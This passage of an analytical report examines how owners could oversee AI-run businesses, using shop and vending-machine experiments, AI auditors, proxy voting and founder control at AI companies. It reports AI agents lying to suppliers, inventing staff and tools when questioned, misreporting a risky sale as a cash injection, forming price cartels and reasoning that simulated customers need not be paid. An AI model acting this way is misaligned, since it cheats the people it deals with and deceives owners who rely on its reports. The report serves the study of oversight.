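Several small experiments give some idea of what would be left for people to check. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic worked with the testing company Andon Labs to have its AI model, Claude, run a shop in Anthropic's office. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stacked the shelves. The shop lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. In the second phase, with newer models, better tools and an AI boss, weekly losses became rare. Andon Labs' *Safety Report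 August 2025* (2025) covers seven AI-run vending machines, including some in other companies' offices. None of the AI agents made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive and subordinate agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000, though much of the money was spent on one-time setup costs. The café was still struggling in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days, according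 to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026).

AI does much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model gets $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can.

| Business | Result | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, second phase, 2025 | Mostly profitable weeks by the end | Sales, prices, messages between the agents; a human checked every purchase |
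| Seven vending machines, to August 2025 | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit | Nearly all customer chats; AI overseers read the rest |
| Andon Market, from April 2026 | $40,000 down by September | Sales to the dollar, on screens in the shop; people approved decisions |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Fees for running the AI matched or exceeded revenue on many days | Deliveries, and whatever the baristas noticed |
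| Simulated vending machine, September 2026 | Average final balances of $9,235 to $15,515 | The balance, plus every email and note and the model's reasoning |

In all of these cases, money was the easiest thing to follow. Anyone could see that the San Francisco manager was running out of cash without understanding how it worked. Conduct was much harder to judge from the accounts. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and never lied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, but it lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. An owner who saw only the two balances would have had no reason to suspect Sol of dishonesty.

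### Records and explanations from the same source

Andon Labs could follow the customer conversations from seven vending machines by hand, but the agents' reasoning, software commands and messages to each other were too much for people to read in full. A large company would produce far more. If it made a million decisions a day, a director who spent 250 hours a year reviewing one decision a minute would see about one in 24,000.

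Directors who can't read everything normally ask someone to explain. An AI manager will readily explain itself, but it may not remember what it did. The Stockholm café's AI ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Andon Labs employee blamed the AI's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, the AI can no longer refer to it. Andon Market's AI manager similarly forgot its own written policy when a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people then reviewed the dismissal and carried it out.

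Other explanations are made up. When one of the vending machine agents had to explain how it set fair prices, it described a pricing team with a compliance officer and a process that somebody "documented and audited regularly". It gave four names when pressed, but no such team existed. Another agent invented a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, including its internal name and inputs, and stuck to its story when an Andon Labs employee accused it of lying. A director who asked these agents about internal controls would have received convincing but false answers. A third agent set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

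The AI also writes the reports that reach the owners. During a "Happy Hour", one agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Its message to Andon Labs called the $1,000 an investment and a major injection of cash, although store credit is a debt to the customer. The message also gave the totals, about $493,000 in costs against $40 in revenue, so Andon Labs could see the danger. But the agent wrote the message only after somebody asked whether the sale was affordable.

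Small errors can also go unnoticed. In the second phase of Project Vend, the AI chief executive announced revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 to go. The remainder should have been $12,350.80, but few people would check the subtraction in thousands of such messages. Andon Market's AI manager made a more basic misstatement when it told a Sherwood News interviewer that it owned the store. In *On Running a Real Business*, the same manager reported after 13 days that revenue was growing. It also warned that the shop would fail quickly without good management, so the report wasn't simply propaganda, but it could not replace the sales figures on the screens.

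Employees on site made up for some of this. The baristas in Stockholm put the AI's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of visitors (Willison, 2026). In San Francisco, a clerk noticed that the manager kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster. A fully automated company would lose this source of information, along with employees like the lawyer at Wirecard.

AI colleagues might report each other instead. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a simulation that tested something close to this. Competing AI agents agreed on a minimum price of $2.15 for water, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed the deal, promptly sold at $2.14. Claude Opus 5 complained to Sol but declined to tell "management", on the grounds that Sol had been competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol reported it to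 management and demanded a penalty. Sol's complaint looks more like a way to hurt a rival than whistleblowing. Management acknowledged reports but never stepped in, so the agents had little reason to take it seriously.

### What AI leaves out

An omission is harder for a board to catch than a false statement, because nothing in the report looks wrong. For example, an AI manager preparing the company's accounts might be unable to open a file from the bank. If it estimates the balance without saying so, the directors will probably assume the balance was confirmed.

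An AI like this could leave some of the work undone without the directors learning of it, even if it never cheated a supplier or a customer. Owners could require every report to list the obstacles the AI met and how it got around them. The owners would have to write that instruction themselves rather than leave it to the AI managers, and somebody would have to compare the lists with the company's other records from time to time.

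Reports can also fail because the AI cannot tell what matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task. When people graded the work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. A board that gets a few pages on a million decisions needs the AI to do this well. These were research tasks, not board briefings, and models are improving quickly, so the result is better evidence of the risk of relying on AI summaries now than of what a future AI-run firm could do.

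### Why AI-run firms could be easier to read

Human managers leave most of their reasoning unrecorded. They make decisions in informal conversations, forget their reasons and hire lawyers before answering questions. An AI-run company could record every instruction, message and payment, along with at least some of the reasoning behind them, and keep the records indefinitely.

The vending machine simulations show how much such a record can reveal. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. By that test, it caught Claude Opus 5.5 multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and telling a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. It also found that Grok 4.7 had written in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An investigator would rarely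 find a human buyer's bluff written out step by step. The record can also clear a model, since Opus 5.5 considered joining price-fixing schemes about thirty times and refused every time.

If the company has kept the model and the information it had at the time, an investigator can also rerun an AI's decision, which is impossible with a person. The investigator can then change one fact and see whether the answer changes. Suppose an AI manager refuses a refund, citing company policy. The investigator could run one copy that expects an audit and another that doesn't. If only the copy that doesn't expect an audit refuses, the policy was not the real reason. To allow for chance, the investigator could run each version a hundred times.

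This method could be used to investigate a concern in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated runs but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an act is than on how easily somebody could detect it. Researchers could test this by repeating the trials with different chances of detection.

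Tests would work less well if the model knew it was being tested. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model's written reasoning may also be incomplete. Andon Labs asks its agents to summarize their reasoning, and it expects that more capable models could learn to leave out their real motives. Emails, orders and bank transfers are better evidence because they record what the company did.

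The case for legible AI firms is therefore good for actions and weaker for motives. It also assumes that somebody outside the AI's control keeps the log. If the AI managers can edit the log or choose what it records, it is no more reliable than the screenshots that EY accepted.

### AI that audits AI

Nobody could read such a log without AI. An AI auditor could examine every entry instead of a sample, which would greatly improve on the 6 percent chance in the earlier example. Suppose a company has a million entries and 1,000 are false. An AI auditor that catches 90 percent of the false entries and wrongly flags half a percent of the rest produces 900 correct warnings and 4,995 mistaken ones. People, or another AI, must then sort through 5,895 cases to find the 900 false entries.

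The auditor also misses 100 false entries. A second auditor with the same 90 percent success rate but unrelated weaknesses would catch 90 of them, leaving 10. A copy of the first auditor would miss all 100. If the two auditors share a blind spot that contains half of the missed entries, the second would miss those 50 and 5 of the others, leaving 55. Hiring more auditors helps only to the extent that they fail in different ways.

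In a small experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic installed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to stop its AI shopkeeper, Claudius, from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought Cash was effective. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, neither AI objected, and a human colleague stopped it.

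Simple procedures helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it quoted them, and its promises became more realistic. A check like this works even if the checker is no wiser than the manager, because it forces a comparison with outside facts. An AI auditor that gets a balance directly from the bank can catch a false figure in the accounts, even if the auditor is a copy of the AI that wrote them. But the auditor has only its own judgment to rely on when it assesses whether a strategy is sensible or an explanation is honest. In Epoch's test, models preferred their own output to better human work, and that bias would be a problem in an auditor reviewing a copy of itself.

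Reading everything also costs money. To save money, Andon Labs shows its AI overseers only short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often cannot verify whether a statement is true. It later has a reasoning model examine much longer stretches. In the simulation, running the business for a year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A business that earns $15,000 could afford a second AI to read everything the first one does, but the Stockholm café could not, because on many days it cannot cover its manager's fees. AI managers with a say in the budget would also help decide how closely they are watched, and boards under competitive pressure may already want fewer checks.

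### Current rules

Audit regulators treat AI as a tool that human auditors use. In 2024, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted rules on analyzing electronic records with software, which apply to financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must consider whether someone could have altered it. Another recent standard requires auditors to confirm cash with whoever holds it, or to get the evidence directly from another knowledgeable outside source. These rules address Wirecard's weakness, and they would work just as well if an AI had written the false ledger. But they cover only financial reporting, so an auditor could approve a profitable company's accounts without learning why its AI managers made their decisions.

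A review published by Britain's Financial Reporting Council in June 2025 found that the six largest audit firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without such measurements, regulators and shareholders cannot tell whether an AI auditor catches more problems than the people it replaces.

American law also requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its financial reports, and they risk prison if they knowingly certify a false one. An AI-run firm would have to keep people in those posts, at least on paper. They could sign honestly while understanding very little, since the penalty applies only if they know the report is false.

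Shareholders would see less than any of these people. A shareholder in a Delaware company who has a proper purpose can inspect its books and records, but in March 2025 the state narrowed this right mainly to formal documents such as minutes, board papers and annual financial statements. To get more, a shareholder usually has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. Even if an AI-run firm kept a perfect log of every decision, its owners might therefore still have to rely on what its AI managers included in the board papers.

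## Who casts the votes: index funds, proxy advisers and AI voting tools

Most savers never vote on what the board papers contain, because they own their shares through a fund. A nurse's pension contributions, for example, might go into an index fund, which holds every company on a list in fixed proportions rather than choosing shares by judgment. The fund owns the shares, so the ballot for a company's annual meeting goes to the fund's manager. The manager's voting team, usually called a stewardship team, often buys research from a proxy adviser, a firm that advises investors how to vote. The team then submits its votes through an electronic platform without consulting the nurse.

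Many fund managers use a proxy adviser's recommendations as default voting instructions, and overriding any default takes effort, according to Brian Daly, who heads the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. He made both points in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fund manager Vanguard alone faces about 170,000 votes at 13,000 companies each year. Fifty people who each spent 1,800 hours a year on nothing else would have about half an hour per vote. That may be enough time to decide whether to reappoint an auditor, but too little to judge whether a company's AI managers should keep running it.

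### Twenty percent of the shares, a quarter of the votes

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold about 20 percent of the US stock market. Their share of the votes is larger, because some other shareholders don't vote. If the three hold 20 percent of a company's shares, and holders of 80 percent of its shares vote, the three cast a quarter of the votes. A proposal then needs a third of the other votes to reach half if all three support it, and two-thirds if all three oppose it.

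The law professor John Coates calls this kind of concentration "the problem of twelve". He warned of "twelve people even potentially controlling most of the economy". Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, also law professors, have nearly the opposite worry, that index managers have too little reason to look closely at any company.

Index fund managers earn little from improving the companies they invest in. For example, a manager might hold 7 percent of a $100 billion company and charge savers 0.05 percent a year. If its voting team spends months on the company and raises its value by 1 percent, the fund's holding gains $70 million, but the manager earns only another $35,000 a year. Rival funds that track the same index get the same percentage gain without doing the work. The manager may also want the company as a client, which is a reason not to annoy its executives.

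Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock have replied that a very large manager can apply what it learns about one governance question to thousands of companies. At the same fee, a voting rule that raised the value of a $5 trillion portfolio by 1 percent would earn the manager $25 million a year in extra fees. That gives an index manager good reason to write a sensible general policy on, say, how companies elect directors, but little reason to investigate whether one company's AI managers are lying to its suppliers. Owners of AI-run firms would need many investigations of that kind.

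Vanguard's record fits both arguments. Brav and colleagues found that in the year to June 2025, the votes of eight Vanguard index funds differed from the boards' recommendations on 1.1 percent of 12,769 items. On 302 items where the largest proxy adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), opposed management, Vanguard still sided with management about nine times in ten. This doesn't prove neglect, since most ballot items are routine and companies may drop a bad plan before it reaches a vote. But according to Georgeson's *2026 Vanguard US policy updates*, Vanguard has also ruled out nominating directors or submitting proposals, so it can vote against a board's proposal but someone else has to suggest an alternative.

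### How far a recommendation moves votes

Much of the demand for proxy advice comes from regulation. In 1988 the US Labor Department told pension managers that voting was part of their duty to savers, and the SEC adopted a voting rule for investment advisers in 2003. Many managers concluded that they had to vote on everything, and buying recommendations was the cheapest way to do it.

The advisers' influence is hard to measure because an adviser and a fund may oppose the same pay plan simply because it is bad. In a 2016 study, the economists Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen addressed this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's rules. ISS examined executive pay more closely if a company's returns to shareholders fell below a certain level. Companies just above and just below that level were much alike, but those below it received more negative recommendations. From this difference, Malenko and Shen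 estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support for a pay plan by 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011.

That is a large effect, but a pay plan that would otherwise get 90 percent support would still pass with 65 percent. The estimate is also old and covers only votes on pay, which don't bind the company.

A proxy adviser's standards can change quickly. ISS supported 39 percent of sustainability-related shareholder resolutions in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025, according to research reported by IPE (2026). It supported half of the environmental resolutions in 2024 and none in 2025. The resolutions may have become weaker, but such a sharp drop probably also reflects a change at ISS.

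### The retreat from standard advice

Political pressure on the proxy advisers grew in late 2025. In the executive order *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*, President Trump (2025) accused ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, of using their power to promote political agendas. According to the order, the two firms control more than 90 percent of the market. The order directed the SEC to assess whether proxy advisers should register as investment advisers, and to analyze whether funds that follow the same adviser are acting as a group, which could bring extra disclosure duties. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to review antitrust investigations of the advisers that states had already begun. In July 2026 the SEC's staff was still working on its policy for how managers vote, according to Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for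 Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026).

Glass Lewis had already decided to stop giving every client the same recommendations. It said "a single perspective is no longer sufficient", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). From September 2027 it will offer four sets of recommendations, which differ mainly on environmental and social questions. It dropped an earlier plan for a set aligned with management.

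Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) predicts that the change will have little effect on votes about pay and directors, because Glass Lewis already applies many clients' own policies. It also predicts that US index funds and public pension funds will choose the same one of the four sets, which would make that set a new standard recommendation in practice.

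In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced both advisers with an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ for votes at US companies, according to Fortune (2026). Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* describes a memo saying that the AI analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to JPMorgan's portfolio managers. People still make the decision, at least formally. But if overriding a default takes effort, the AI's recommendations could have as much influence at JPMorgan as an adviser's would. Wells Fargo also plans to rely less on standard recommendations but may keep using the advisers' research, according to Mondaq's *SEC and large banks continue pushback on proxy advisers after JPMorgan*.

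Daly also suggested that index funds consider whether they should vote on some matters at all. Abstaining would give the remaining voters more influence. In the earlier example, if the three big managers abstained, turnout would fall from 80 to 60 percent of the shares. A founder with 15 percent of the shares would then cast 25 percent of the votes instead of about 19 percent, even without stock that carries extra votes.

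### Handing votes back to savers

The three big managers have begun to let some clients choose how the fund votes their portion of its shares. They pick a general policy from a menu instead of voting on individual items. At BlackRock, clients with $812 billion of the $3.65 trillion in eligible index holdings take part, but many of those clients are institutions. Vanguard's clients are mostly individuals, so its program is a better test of whether ordinary savers want to vote.

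Participation has grown quickly but is still low. Vanguard (2025) reports that more than 82,000 investors had chosen a policy by July 2025, and Vanguard (2026) puts the number at more than half a million. The program is open to nearly 22 million investors, according to Vanguard's *Investor Choice*, so a little over 2 percent have chosen. In an earlier Vanguard survey, 66 percent of respondents said they would take part if their retirement plan offered the choice.

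The menu also leaves out a lot of information. Brav and colleagues compared three of the policies with Vanguard's own votes in the year to June 2025. The ESG policy emphasizes environmental, social and governance risks, and the adviser Egan-Jones designed the wealth-focused policy to put shareholder value first.

| Policy on the menu | Differed from Vanguard on all items | On directors | On executive pay | On auditors | On environmental proposals |
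|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with the board | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | 4.7% | 1.4% | 25.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 28.3% | 23.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 65.3% |

A saver who picks the ESG policy because she worries about the climate will also vote against many companies' auditors, because the policy opposes any auditor that has served for 20 years or more. The ESG policy differed from Glass Lewis's standard advice in 1,014 director elections. Brav and colleagues found no reason for 350 of these votes in the published guidelines.

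They also estimated that sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way if all of Vanguard's index holdings had voted the way the program's participants chose. In 2024, two proposals by dissident shareholders would have failed instead of passing, because many participants had chosen to vote with management. In 2025, the participants' choices helped challengers whom Vanguard had opposed. The estimate assumes that the millions who ignored the program would choose like the few who joined, which is doubtful. Still, the results make it plausible that passing votes to savers would weaken the big managers more reliably than it would weaken boards.

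Some savers use their choice to hand the vote to the board. In 2024, 30.3 percent of participants chose the board-aligned policy, according to Vanguard, and another 43 percent chose Vanguard's own policy, which rarely differs from the board-aligned one. ExxonMobil introduced a similar arrangement that lets people who own its shares directly give a standing instruction to vote with the board at future meetings. The SEC's staff raised no objection to the plan in September 2025.

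In September 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot, leaving the matter to state law and company charters. Average support for such proposals had risen to 27.9 percent that year, though the number of proposals fell, according to Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*.

Challengers could still raise a proposal at the meeting itself. But under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), a company holding other shareholders' proxies could vote them at its own discretion on more of these proposals, unless those shareholders opted out. In an AI-run firm whose directors follow their AI's advice, this discretion and the standing instructions would both let the AI managers decide how to vote their owners' shares.

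### Language models as voters

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested whether a language model could do a proxy adviser's job. They gave Meta's Llama the text of shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, along with the sponsor's arguments and the board's reply. Its recommendations to vote for or against matched those of the proxy adviser ISS 71.7 percent of the time, and 75 percent when it also had ISS's published guidelines. Agreement was lowest on proposals that the guidelines told ISS to decide case by case, which made up nearly 45 percent of proposals by 2021.

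ISS isn't always right, so the cases where the model disagreed with it are more interesting than the cases where they matched. Proposals that the model favored received more support from shareholders, even after Lee and Souther accounted for ISS's recommendation. The Deal reported that the difference was 2 to 6 percent in an earlier version of the study. When the model favored an environmental or social proposal, the company tended to have more environmental or social incidents the following year. ISS's recommendations did not predict these incidents. The model was also more likely to support a proposal that ISS opposed if the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant. This might mean that companies can influence ISS, but companies that hire consultants may differ in other ways.

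These results are encouraging, but they cover only shareholder proposals, which come with written arguments from both sides, and not mergers or director elections. The votes also took place before Meta released Llama, so the model's training data may have included some of the outcomes.

The communications firm Kekst CNC asked four language models about fights over board seats between 2023 and 2025. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* reports that activist shareholders won at least one seat in 41 percent of these fights, and that the models were more likely to support them than ISS, Glass Lewis or the actual voters were. In well over half of their answers, the models treated the proxy advisers' recommendations as a deciding factor, so a fund that replaces its adviser with a language model may still be following the adviser's recommendations.

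*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every saver in a fund an AI representative that learns her views from questionnaires or interviews. For each ballot item, the AI estimates the probability that she would vote yes. The fund multiplies each probability by the saver's share of the fund's money and adds up the results.

Suppose a fund has three savers, with $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 invested, and the AI estimates their chances of voting yes at 40, 90 and 80 percent. Weighted by investment, support is 59 percent (0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 80). If the fund rounds each saver's answer to yes or no before adding, the largest saver's answer becomes a no and support falls to 40 percent. A fund that casts all its votes with the majority would support the proposal without rounding and oppose it with rounding. The system's designer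 can therefore decide a close vote by choosing whether to round, without misrepresenting anyone's views.

Fulay and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on real savers. They warn that the AI may predict some groups' views better than others', and that savers may lose interest once an AI votes for them. They hope AI could eventually predict how a saver would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. Such predictions could lead to better votes, but a saver would find it hard to tell a good prediction from a manipulative one, since either might contradict what she thinks now.

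### Whether anybody reads the ballot

AI could give ordinary savers an informed vote for the first time. They ignore ballots mainly because one tiny vote isn't worth a few minutes of reading, and AI can do most of that reading for them. Daly imagines an AI agent that checks hundreds of ballots against a client's values almost for free, though he wants people to review its work. But savers would still have to say what they want. About 98 percent of those eligible for Vanguard's program haven't picked a policy, so most votes would follow whatever default the fund's manager sets.

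The opposite possibility is that AI managers write a proposal and AI voters approve it without any person reading it. Tests so far give no sign that language models are lenient toward management, since the models in Kekst CNC's test were tougher on boards than human voters were. But people wrote most or all of what those models read. An AI-run firm could test thousands of drafts of its proposal on publicly available models and file the one they approve most often.

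The same wording might then work on many funds at once, because funds' in-house voting tools will probably run on the same few underlying models, according to Kekst CNC. If AI tools cast 60 percent of the votes at a company and half of those votes come from tools that use one model, that model determines 30 percent of the total, more than the three big fund managers do in the earlier example. Epoch AI found that models are biased toward their own output, which would make this worse if the company's managers and the voting tools used the same model.

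AI voting would probably be an improvement for routine items, where votes now often follow a default that nobody examines closely. It is much riskier for the few votes that decide who runs a company or whether to sell it. These are rare enough for people to read the proposals themselves, and a fund could require its voting team to do so. The team would also need evidence that did not come from the company's AI managers.

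### Which endings depend on human votes

Owners could grow rich without voting much, as long as the AI managers obey the board and the board pays out the profits. Human votes would then matter mainly as a last resort for replacing directors who refuse to pay.

Concentrated voting could help a small group take control of a company, or help shareholders stop it. The group would need to win over only a few stewardship teams, or the people who write the instructions for those teams' AI tools. But the teams could also organize a shareholder revolt much faster than millions of savers could. Their votes would no longer matter once the company's AI took its orders from a committee that shareholders don't elect.

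Human votes could do the most to prevent the outcome in which competition pushes all owners aside. Index managers own stakes in nearly all listed companies and, unlike other investors, can't sell the ones they dislike. In principle, they could vote for the same limits on AI managers at every company, so that the limits wouldn't cause any of these companies to lose ground to another.

Index fund managers could face an antitrust lawsuit if they campaigned together to slow automation. In 2024, eleven states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the managers' climate activism had reduced coal production and broken antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since supported the states' position, as Brav and colleagues note. Managers can reduce this risk by passing their votes to savers, but millions of savers would then have to want the same limits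 on automation at the same time.

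## What votes are worth under founder control, dual-class shares and trusts

Funds and savers could not impose limits on automation at a company whose founder holds most of the votes, even if they all wanted the same limits. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders together, and Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Ordinary shareholders don't elect the bodies that choose all or most of the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

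### A majority of the votes from a tenth of the shares

Founders usually keep control through a dual-class share structure, in which one class of shares carries more votes per share than the other. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while the public's 90 shares carry one each. She casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent. With ten votes per share, a founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares (about 9.1 percent) for a majority.

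Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls 60 percent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). If every other shareholder supported a proposal he opposed, it would get 40 percent and fail. The managers Berle and Means studied were less secure, since a rich and determined owner like Rockefeller could still organize a shareholder revolt.

Some companies limit how long the extra votes last. A sunset clause turns the founder's shares into ordinary ones after a fixed number of years, or when the founder dies, leaves or sells most of her stock. Without one, a founder can keep control for decades.

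Stock exchanges also relax their rules for these companies. Nasdaq calls a company a "controlled company" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set pay and nominate directors. Outside shareholders therefore lose this protection in the companies where they have the least say in choosing the board.

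Outside shareholders can still sue, but how easily depends on where the company is incorporated. In 2018 a Tesla shareholder with nine shares challenged Musk's pay, and in January 2024 a Delaware judge voided the package, worth about $56 billion. Delaware's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, but by then Musk had reincorporated Tesla and SpaceX in Texas. Since 2025, Texas has allowed a listed company to set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of its stock, for shareholders who sue on its behalf. If SpaceX set the maximum, shareholders would have needed about $53 billion worth of shares to sue at its listing value of $1.77 trillion. Delaware also restricted shareholder lawsuits in 2025, with a law that protects many deals between a company and its controlling shareholder if independent directors or the outside shareholders approve them.

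### Who chooses the directors

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Their stake in the company | What other shareholders can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | About 13% | Nothing that he opposes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half of the votes between them in 2025 | Roughly a tenth | Nothing that both oppose |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk, with about 85% of the votes | 42%, by one estimate | Nothing that he opposes |
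| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | 26% | They cannot elect or remove any director |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven; the seven co-founders normally choose the other three | Trust: none; founders: roughly 10% | Very little, unless the founders are deadlocked |

Founder control is a little weaker at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin must vote together to exercise it. If they voted against each other, the other shareholders would decide.

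Founder control is tightest at SpaceX. The public's Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. investingLive (2026) reports that Musk holds 93.6 percent of Class B and 12.3 percent of Class A, which gives him 85.1 percent of the votes. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board, and both classes together elect the rest.

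At SpaceX, only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, but SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk.

Before the listing, a group of fund overseers objected that Musk could be fired only if he voted for his own removal. According to their letter, described in Fortune (2026), he held 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes. Investors bought the shares anyway. At Tesla, Musk had wanted less voting power than that. He wrote in early 2024 that about 25 percent of the votes would make him influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned".

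### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion, but got very little say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, two of which each consist of a single share with no right to profits.

A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to Anthropic's shareholders. It belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders. Issuing new stock can't dilute its voting power, which doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares the founders keep (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but the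 founders would keep their majority on those matters even if they gave away 98 percent.

This separates votes from financial stakes more completely than ordinary dual-class shares do. A founder with ten-vote shares loses her majority if her stake falls below 9.1 percent. Anthropic's founders together own roughly 10 percent of the company. If they gave away 98 percent of that, they would own about 0.2 percent and bear about $2,000 of every $1 million the company lost.

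The founders' control has two limits. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. This would slow any attempt to replace the board.

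The other special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The share gives the trust the power to elect and remove four of the seven directors, and it never expires. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a stated purpose instead of for the benefit of particular people. The trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic's board appointed the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. One current trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

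*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust can replace directors but has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can also lose its board majority if one of its seats is vacant. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

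It is harder to tell who can overrule the trust, because the trust agreement isn't public. Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule it with the support of employees, who receive their own class of voting stock. If he is right, insiders can now overrule the trust without the consent of outside owners.

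The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its earlier investors to approve the founders' voting control. People considering the shares in November could only accept those terms or not buy.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

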